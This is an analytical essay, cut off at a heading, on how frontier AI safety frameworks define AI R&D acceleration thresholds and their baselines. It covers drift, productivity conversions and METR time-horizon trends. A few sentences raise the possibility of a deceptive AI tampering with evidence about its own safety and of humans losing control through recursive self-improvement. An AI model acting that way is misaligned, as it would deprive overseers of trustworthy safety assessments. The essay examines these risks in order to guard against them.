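# Thresholds for AI-driven research acceleration: fixed historical baselines or comparison with the previous model

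## What an acceleration threshold measures and what it is compared with

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary documents setting out the severe risks they will test their models for and the safeguards they will add as the models improve. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, originally proposed the idea of such policies. Lawmakers have since drawn on them, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Nine of the twelve frameworks use thresholds, which means the developer describes a capability, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model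 has it.

Six of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, also cover AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. The concern here is largely with speed. An acceleration threshold is the level of AI-driven speed-up in AI R&D at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny. Anthropic set its level at a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold. A framework has no definite threshold unless it specifies both what is being measured and what it is compared with, even if it gives a precise number.

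### Why faster research counts as a risk

The other dangers in a safety framework, such as help with weapons or sabotage by an AI system, grow as models become more capable, so they arrive sooner and closer together if models improve much faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as one reason for watching AI R&D in particular. The other reason is that AI R&D probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, and progress there is easier to assess than in other fields. When the company first added such a threshold, in October 2024, it also feared that rapid advances would outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. Testing a model and building safeguards for it takes months, and that time does not get shorter just because the next model comes early.

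AI that speeds up AI R&D also creates a feedback loop, because it leads to better AI, which may speed up AI R&D further. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with data from inside the company, warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. A less obvious worry is that once research is heavily automated, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and a deceptive system could then tamper with the evidence for or against its own safety.

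The threshold is meant as an early warning, so crossing it does not mean that a model is already dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

The consequences of crossing a threshold differ by developer and have changed over time. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if the required safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this rule as a binary trigger, which the company dropped when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then submit any risk report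 covering that model to a full external review if the public version is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. It has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations. For example, if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The policy also lists plans for security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic alignment assessments.

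OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. At both companies, crossing a threshold can cause delays, add expense or reduce privacy, so each company has some interest in how its threshold is interpreted.

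### Three references

Most of the argument over these thresholds concerns one fraction, the acceleration ratio:

acceleration ratio = present rate of AI progress ÷ reference rate

A ratio of 2 means that AI is progressing twice as fast as the reference. There are three main candidates for the reference.

A *fixed baseline* stays the same from release to release. It may be the pace of AI progress over a past period, such as 2018 to 2024, or a worker, such as a researcher with the tools of 2024. Every later gain counts towards the total, including gains unrelated to AI's help, such as those from a larger stock of chips.

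The *last assessed model* is the most recent model to have had a full risk assessment, and it may be older than the last one released. Comparing a new model with it is the easiest comparison to make, because both models exist and a developer can run the same tests on each. But this gives a difference between two models, not a rate. To measure acceleration, the developer has to divide that difference by the time between the models and compare the result with an earlier rate.

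Comparing each model with its predecessor can also miss drift, a large total change that builds up over several models, because the baseline moves each time. If each of four successive models raises the pace of research by 20 per cent over its predecessor, the pace more than doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), though no single comparison shows an increase of more than 20 per cent.

The *no-AI pace* is an estimate of how fast AI would now be progressing if AI systems were not helping with the research. Comparing actual progress with this pace isolates AI's contribution, which the threshold is meant to measure, but nobody can observe that pace.

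A hypothetical laboratory made one unit of progress a year in 2024 and makes three now. Without AI, more chips and staff would have raised its pace to two units, and its pace was already 2.5 when it last assessed a model in full. Its acceleration ratio is 3 against the fixed 2024 baseline, 1.5 against the no-AI pace and 1.2 against the pace at the last assessment. If the threshold is 2, the laboratory exceeds it only when compared with the fixed baseline.

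### From lines of code to researcher productivity

The discussion so far has assumed that the quantity measured is the rate of AI progress. Developers also measure how much code is written and estimate how much more productive their researchers have become, and these numbers are far larger. The quantity therefore has to be chosen before the baseline, because a careful choice of baseline won't fix a ratio that measures the wrong thing.

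The largest of the numbers is for code output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The baseline is steady enough, since the amount per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Anthropic added that 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity over quality.

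How much of an overstatement? Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work it out in an analysis that presents Kwa's own opinion, with which others at METR disagree. Kwa (2026) begins from the fact that coding is only a part of research. The rest is thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. The simplest way to combine the two parts is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula from economics:

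Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is a researcher's total output, C is the code, N is everything else, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by M and leaves everything else unchanged, total output rises by a factor of U = M^β. For example, if coding took half the time (β = 1/2) and AI multiplies the code by eight (M = 8), then U = √8, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular relation between code and other work, but extra code might be nearly useless without extra thinking to go with it. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general function, in which a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. U barely changes. If the two are strong complements (σ = 0.5), researchers shift hours to the other work, which is now the bottleneck, and coding falls to 17 per cent of their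 time. For total code still to have risen eightfold, an hour of coding must yield about 23 times as much as before, and U is 2.75. If the two are close substitutes (σ = 3), researchers spend 95 per cent of their time coding, an hour of it needs to yield only 4.2 times as much, and U is 3.07. This stability is partly luck, because the first-order effect of σ vanishes when M equals e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to the value of 8 used here.

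The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 while acknowledging substantial uncertainty about it. With eight times the code, the same formula gives about 1.9 times the output if β is 0.3 and about 4.3 times if β is 0.7. How researchers divided their time before AI therefore matters far more than the details of substitution, and a developer could try to establish that division from its own records.

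There are also reasons to distrust the eightfold figure. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 METR trial, which randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true factor at Anthropic were 1.83, the middle of that range, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold and the researcher's gain to roughly 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times the baseline.

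A subtler problem is that AI writes some code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In an example from Anthropic's essay, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in April 2026, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. The fixes were useful, but it would be odd to credit the company with four extra years of research, since it would never have spent four years on them. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun. On the other hand, Kwa's basic calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. A 1.3-fold speed-up of the remaining work would raise the result from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

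A developer could ask its staff directly instead of measuring code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that their output was about 4 times as large with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such self-reports have a poor record. In the METR trial that counted lines of code, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about as much. Their inexperience with the tools explains part of the slowdown.

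The
phrase "4 times as productive" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from an AI safety organisation to the system card (the report that a developer publishes about a new model), separates several meanings. "Serial labour acceleration" of 4 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything four times faster. Having four times as many employees would benefit the company much less. The gain may be smaller still if "4 times" means that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, because some of that work was worth doing only with AI. Redwood Research put the serial figure for Mythos Preview at about 1.55, with low confidence, whereas Anthropic's staff had said 4. Anyone setting a productivity threshold would have to specify which of these meanings they intended.

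### From productivity to progress

Redwood Research estimates that if research labour became four times faster, AI progress would be about 1.75 times faster.

Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. Faster researchers do not bring more chips with them. Redwood Research models the speed of AI R&D as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so that four times the labour with the same compute gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15. That figure covers better algorithms and the like. AI also improves because developers train models with more computing power, and quicker researchers do nothing for this part directly. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress and the growth of training compute for one third, the total is

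⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

A full doubling of progress would take labour about 5.3 times as fast.

Redwood Research presents these constants as guesses. It also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.3, the fourfold speed-up of labour makes progress only 1.3 times faster, and doubling the rate of progress would require labour to be more than 20 times as fast. With 0.7, progress is already 2.1 times faster. A threshold of 2 falls between these results, so a developer and its critics could agree about staff productivity and still disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold. Such a disagreement arose over Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research took this to mean a labour speed-up of about 40 times, which it thought would much more than double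 the rate of progress.

The same conversion can be applied to the code figure. Kwa applies only the first step, which turns 2.83 times the researcher output into 1.77 times the speed of R&D. This is close to Redwood Research's 1.75 but measures something narrower, because it leaves out the third of progress that comes from training compute. Including that third lowers the result to about 1.5. Kwa's preferred estimate is that eight times the code amounts to 2.5 times the researcher output, which on these assumptions gives about 1.4 times the progress.

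Diminishing returns widen the gap further over time. Redwood Research's calculation describes a single moment and deliberately leaves them out. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, includes them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Using simpler assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling progress initially requires a 4- to 9-fold speed-up of labour. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, and each new one then takes more work, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up is perhaps 10-fold, with a wide margin of error, and notes that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12-fold by the autumn of 2026. The conversion between productivity and progress therefore changes over time, and a developer that worked it out in the spring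 would have to work it out again in the autumn.

### Which quantity Anthropic chose

Anthropic's February 2026 policy set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress itself or to researcher productivity. On 2 April, the company explained in its update log that it meant a doubled "rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities", not doubled researcher productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

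Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, which may well be a fair account of what it had meant all along. But the two readings differ greatly. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling productivity makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress requires more than five times the productivity. If Kwa's central estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their productivity by the second quarter of 2026. If the threshold referred to productivity, the company would therefore have met it months before announcing that it had.

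There is still a good case for measuring progress rather than code or productivity, because the danger lies in how fast capable models arrive. A laboratory whose staff write eight times as much code without getting there sooner has not added much to that danger. The case against is that progress shows up later, in finished models, whereas code and productivity can be measured while the work is going on. Kwa also finds the high bar alarming, because even by the narrower conversion, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive before the threshold was met, which essentially requires AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding. Anthropic concedes part of this point in its policy, which allows that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter obligations may be sensible.

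### The thresholds side by side

None of the three developers in the table below defines its threshold by comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic instead uses that comparison to decide when a new assessment is due. It publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. In its October 2024 policy, the trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements after training.

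The frameworks of Magic, Microsoft and Amazon do not seem to depart from this pattern. METR describes the threat such policies address as AI that automates research "at an expert-human level", so the standard is a human worker. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework and Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which METR compared in December 2025.

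| Developer and level | Quantity | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | Rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, at double the reference | The no-AI pace and also the fastest extended pace observed without significant help from AI |
| Anthropic, full substitution | Ability to replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Anthropic's own research staff |
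| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher, equal to a capable mid-career engineer as assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time needed for one generation of model improvement, at a fifth of the reference; or a superhuman AI research scientist | The pace of 2024; or human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of AI progress, "substantially" faster | Historical rates |
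| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do all the work of a team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Google's own research teams |

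## Using a past period of AI progress as the baseline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a threshold that compares present AI progress with past progress. Anthropic chose a six-year period as its baseline, OpenAI chose a single year, and Google DeepMind gave no dates. The choice of period matters because AI progress seems to have sped up around 2024, so a pace that is ordinary for the years since then can look dramatic against an earlier baseline.

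### Anthropic's average for 2018 to 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the threshold as the ability to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". A model would cross it if Anthropic observed or projected one year of growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model equal to two years of growth at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024.

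To put a number on this, Anthropic multiplied three yearly growth factors. Training compute for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after training a further 3-fold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Growth of 35x per year compounds to 1,225x (35 × 35) over two years, which Anthropic rounded to "~1000x". The rounding makes the threshold slightly easier to reach, since a thousandfold increase takes a little over 23 months at the old pace.

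The weakest of these numbers is the 3 for improvements after training. Anthropic took the other two factors from published research but called this one an "informal estimate". In the same policy, it said it had no metric for fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it counted them in calendar months. Yet the factor makes up about 31 per cent of the yearly growth on a logarithmic scale, and squaring magnifies any error in it. The threshold would have been about 550-fold if Anthropic had guessed 2, and about 2,200-fold if it had guessed 4. An error matters less if Anthropic measures the present in the same way as the past, because an error in both rates partly cancels when one is divided by the other. It matters more if someone uses the thousandfold figure outside the policy.

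The definition refers to the world's most capable model, so a competitor's training run could take Anthropic over its own threshold. The numerical test also doesn't check what caused the progress. If algorithms and post-training methods improved at their usual combined rate of 8.4-fold a year, training compute would have to grow about 119-fold in a year to make up the thousandfold increase. The test would count this as dramatic acceleration even if AI had done none of the research. Developers are unlikely to expand compute that fast, but a smaller surge in spending would still bring one closer to the threshold.

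On the other hand, the word "projected" makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because Anthropic could act on a forecast instead of waiting for the full year to pass.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the test and its arithmetic but named the threshold AI R&D-5 and raised the minimum security it required. The 2024 version had required at least enough security to stop non-state attackers from stealing a model, though Anthropic expected to need more. The 2025 version required protection against state-level attackers from the start.

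Under both versions, Anthropic could also rule out the threshold without estimating the pace of progress, by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was becoming harder to show by the end of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a person about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline in its rewritten policy of February 2026, but later replaced it with an estimate of the pace of progress without AI.

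### OpenAI's single year and Google's undated history

Crossing the Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a harsher consequence, because the company must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator uses a past period as its baseline, and a model meets it by causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, so OpenAI evidently estimated that this step had originally taken about twenty weeks.

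A one-year baseline, illustrated by one pair of models, is easier to picture than a six-year average but much less stable. One unusually quick or slow release barely changes a six-year average. If the baseline is a single step between two models, it depends entirely on how long that step took, which depends on whether OpenAI counts from a preview, an announcement or a general release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses even looser wording. It places a model at "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if the model has helped to develop AI, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework does not specify the years, the multiple, or whether the progress is Google's own or the whole field's. Unlike Anthropic's numerical test, it requires AI to have contributed to the speed-up. It also allows Google to judge whether a model has reached this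 level from its own data on how much it has accelerated its research, because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into such research than Google does.

The missing dates are a bigger problem than the missing number. If "historical" means everything up to the present, the baseline rises as progress speeds up. If a field advances at a pace of 1 for six years and then at a pace of 2, the acceleration ratio is 2 when the faster pace begins. Three years later, the average over all nine years is 1.33 and the ratio has fallen to 1.5, although nothing has slowed down. A developer that did not cross the threshold in the first year might never cross it at that pace. Google may well intend a fixed period, and loose wording does leave room for judgement where a precise number would lead to arguments over decimals. But outsiders cannot check the result, and adding a closing date would have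 no downside for Google.

### Why a fixed period resists drift

When the baseline period has a closing date, the number of releases doesn't affect the result. Suppose a developer reaches Anthropic's thousandfold increase through twelve monthly releases. Each release then needs only 1.78 times the effective compute of the one before, compared with 1.34 times for a month at the old pace. No single release would alarm anyone, but together they multiply to a thousandfold over the year. The increase over the fixed baseline is the same as it would be for one enormous release.

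Comparing the current pace with the past rate also measures the full increase when progress speeds up gradually from one model to the next. The developer cannot reduce that figure by releasing more often, renaming its models or skipping an assessment.

This protection depends on measuring the old period and the present in the same way, which becomes harder every year. When METR updated its measure of AI capabilities in January 2026, for example, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had covered before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For models from before 2023, METR joined its old estimates to the new ones. A baseline that begins in 2018 needs many such joins, and each one could distort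 the comparison.

### What the choice of years does

METR's 50% time horizon is the best public illustration of how much the choice of baseline years matters. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. None of the three developers uses this measure in its threshold, and it does not necessarily rise in step with effective compute. But the record goes back to 2019, and anyone can try different baselines on it.

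METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have been faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Dividing 7 by 3.6 gives an acceleration ratio of 1.94, just short of twice the earlier pace.

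Using other years as the baseline gives very different answers. The table compares each doubling time from METR's January update, which covers two versions of its task suite, with the November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

| Reference years | Task suite | Doubling time | November 2026 pace ÷ reference pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, rounded by METR | Original | 7 months | 1.94 |
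| 2019–2025, unrounded | Original | 196 days | 1.79 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 1.51 |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 1.19 |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 0.99 |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 0.81 |

The present pace is therefore either almost twice the reference or somewhat below it. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* gives Cotra's figure for early 2026. The November pace is about 0.97 times the pace implied by that figure, which falls in the same range.

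The closest match to Anthropic's old baseline would be a period that ends before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimates that the horizon grew roughly threefold a year until then, doubling about every 7.6 months. With that period as the baseline, the ratio is 2.1. On this measure, a threshold of 2 therefore falls between the ratios given by two equally defensible definitions of the slow years, one ending at the start of 2024 and one running into 2025. Rounding also affects the result, since 196 days is closer to six and a half months than to seven. The statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. METR's 95 per cent interval for the long-run doubling time is 162 to 223 days, which allows a ratio from about 1.5 to 2.0 even if the November figure is exactly right.

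These ratios also mix changes in AI with changes in the tests. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. With the new suite, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The trend became steeper even though the models were the same, and METR thought it was now measuring a slightly different trend.

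Two later changes also affect the comparison. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent, which probably lengthens the 89-day figure by a few days. The November update then added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 3.6 months and the 89 days therefore come from different tests, so the ratio of 0.81 is poor evidence that progress has slowed. The table suggests that the horizon has grown quickly and fairly steadily since 2024, and that it grew much more slowly before then.

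The choice of years has already misled someone who knew the data well. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that the recent trend was faster. A month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after the model with a five-hour horizon. The interval around the estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

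Other measures also suggest a break around 2024. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, has risen faster since early 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found acceleration on three measures of AI capability but not on a fourth. The three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. It also had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth measure, so it could have missed a break there.

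The cause of the break matters when choosing the baseline years. The most likely cause is that developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answers. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. If that account is right, much of the 1.94 did not come from AI doing research. Gains from the new method count as acceleration if the baseline ends in early 2024, but as normal progress if it begins in 2024.

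The choice of baseline period depends on what the threshold is for. If the danger is that capable models arrive faster than anyone can test them, the cause of the acceleration doesn't matter and the older baseline is the right one. If the threshold is meant to detect AI accelerating its own development, the older baseline will give false alarms. A later baseline, from years when the new method was already in use but AI did little of the research, comes closer to measuring that effect.

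A later baseline does not guarantee a low ratio, because the ratio also depends on the measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a baseline that falls almost entirely within the fast years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

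### Objections to OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's reference year, 2024, falls after the break in the trend, when progress was faster, so its fivefold multiple is harder to reach. If METR's trend since 2024 is a fair guide to the pace of that year, time horizons would have to double every 18 to 22 days to reach the Critical level, compared with every 39 days if the baseline were the pace of 2019 to 2025.

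*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that this is far too late. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace rises to five times that of 2024 and stays there. Six months at that pace amount to 30 months of progress. The post puts the total at roughly three years, which is reasonable once the run-up is included. If the pace climbed evenly from one to five times that of 2024 over two months, the climb would add six months of progress, for a total of three years. A climb spread over a year would add three years of progress, for a total of five and a half. If "several months" means three, the time at full speed adds only 15 months of progress.

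The post contrasts OpenAI's multiple of 5 with Anthropic's 2. The thresholds are closer in the total progress they require. Anthropic's two years of progress in one year is 24 months, against OpenAI's 30, though the months are not quite the same size because the companies chose different reference years. The tests differ more when the pace falls between the two multiples. If AI progress ran at four times the reference rate for a whole year, the developer would cross Anthropic's threshold after six months but would never cross OpenAI's on its lagging indicator, despite four years' worth of progress.

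OpenAI's design has some merits. The lower High level is meant to prompt investment in safety research and security before the Critical level is reached. A company that has promised to halt development also has good reason to want more than one fast release as evidence. For example, Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in only two on Anthropic's version of the capability index. That is three times the usual pace, but Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, including Anthropic catching up after a weak spell, or an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. Requiring the pace to last for several months guards against such cases. However, a threshold of 3 could include the same requirement, so this doesn't explain why the multiple has to be 5.

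The post's other main objection is that nobody could tell whether OpenAI had reached the lagging indicator. OpenAI does not define a "generational model improvement", explain how to establish that two improvements are equivalent, or specify how many months count as "several". The example of o1 and o3 helps a little, but it isn't enough to judge whether a later pair of models is as far apart. The post points out that measurement is poor even where researchers have tried hardest. For pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, Epoch AI's 95 per cent interval for the pace of algorithmic progress runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold range. Improvements from later stages of training are even harder to measure.

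This objection partly works against the demand for a lower threshold. If measurement is too uncertain to confirm a fivefold acceleration, confirming a twofold one would be even harder, so a developer that lowers its multiple also needs a better measure. But OpenAI could supply the missing definitions now, even if the data are noisy. It could name a benchmark or index, state how far apart o1 and o3 are on it, and replace "several" with a number. Until it does, the leading indicator is a weak substitute, because OpenAI offers no test for a "superhuman research-scientist agent" either.

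These gaps matter more when the developer evaluates itself. According to the post, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The framework also allows OpenAI, subject to several conditions, to relax its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protections.

The post proposes a fixed level of ability as the threshold instead of a reference period. OpenAI would halt once METR's 50% time horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, and an independent body would judge whether that had happened. This threshold can't drift, and nobody has to argue about which years were normal. It doesn't measure speed, though, so a developer could accelerate for a long time before reaching it. METR's tests also couldn't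 measure a horizon that long when the post appeared. Two months of work is more than 300 hours, whereas METR's longest tasks took about 30, and within days METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

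## Using a human researcher's output as the baseline

A developer can also describe a researcher's job and ask whether AI can do it. A job is easier to picture than a rate of progress, and a company that employs researchers can watch them at work. But jobs change, and AI is changing the researcher's job quickly.

### Thresholds that describe a job

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold of this kind called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It was the lower of two levels, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, covered dramatic acceleration. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic needed security strong enough to stop non-state attackers from stealing it. The company also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned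 goals and explained how it had reduced them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This is a fairly low bar. One engineer per researcher would roughly double the number of people doing research, which by Redwood Research's formula would make AI progress at most about 1.3 times as fast. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, judges that the level is not too high, because models below it "aren't scary in this category".

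Google requires much more at its automation level 1. The model must be able to do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" probably means every such team, but a reader could take it to mean that one is enough. The second reading may be much easier to satisfy, because some teams' work is much easier to automate. Google recommends stronger security at this level than at its acceleration level, since a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more powerful ones.

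Anthropic's current test is whether AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. A system that cost three times as much as the staff it replaced would meet this test but not Google's. The looser limit makes more sense for an early warning, because a company in a close race might well pay three times as much for research that never stops.

### How the bar rises while the wording stays the same

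Neither Anthropic nor Google specifies which year's version of the job is the baseline, so "entry-level researcher" means whatever such researchers do at the time of the test. As staff hand tasks to AI, their job increasingly consists of what AI cannot yet do, and the AI fails the test because of those remaining tasks.

Here is a hypothetical junior researcher's 40-hour week before and after the laboratory adopts AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

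| Task | Hours in 2024 | Hours in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 18 | 0 |
| Launching and watching training runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plotting and summarising results | 6 | 0 |
| Judging whether a result is sound | 4 | 12 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 4 | 10 |
| Discussing the work with colleagues | 2 | 4 |
| Coordinating a dozen AI agents | 0 | 14 |

Suppose the laboratory's 2026 model can do everything in the first three rows without help. It can then do 30 of the 40 hours in the 2024 job, or 75 per cent, but none of the 2026 job. A year later, a new model can also judge results, choose experiments and discuss them as well as a junior researcher. It can do the whole 2024 job, so it crosses a threshold based on that list. But it can do only 26 of the 40 hours in the 2026 job, or 65 per cent, because nobody yet trusts it to coordinate other agents. By then the job has probably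 changed again. If the laboratory keeps updating the baseline to match the current job, it could truthfully report for years that its model cannot do an entry-level researcher's work.

Something similar is happening at OpenAI, though its figures cover research staff in general rather than juniors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which presents internal data and was published in September, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Between January and August, researchers used agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output. People still do the planning, so it is becoming a larger part of a researcher's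 job there.

Google's threshold could shift more abruptly. If AI took over everything a team did, Google would presumably disband the team or give it other work. Google could then compare the model only with teams that AI had not replaced.

The bar could also fall if junior staff ended up doing little except approving what agents produced, because a model might then replace them without being very capable. A company might also stop hiring juniors, which would leave nobody to compare the model with. Anthropic's current test is less exposed to these changes because it covers the whole research staff, so moving a task from junior to senior staff makes no difference. But the baseline can still change if the staff as a whole takes on new kinds of work.

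If the worry is that a company might no longer need any people in its research, the test should use the work people do now, because a model that could do only the work of 2024 would still leave them plenty to do. That is a good reason not to tie a test of full replacement to the job as it was in a particular year. The reason is weaker for AI R&D-4, which Anthropic placed below dramatic acceleration and so presumably expected models to reach first.

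### What a date clause needs

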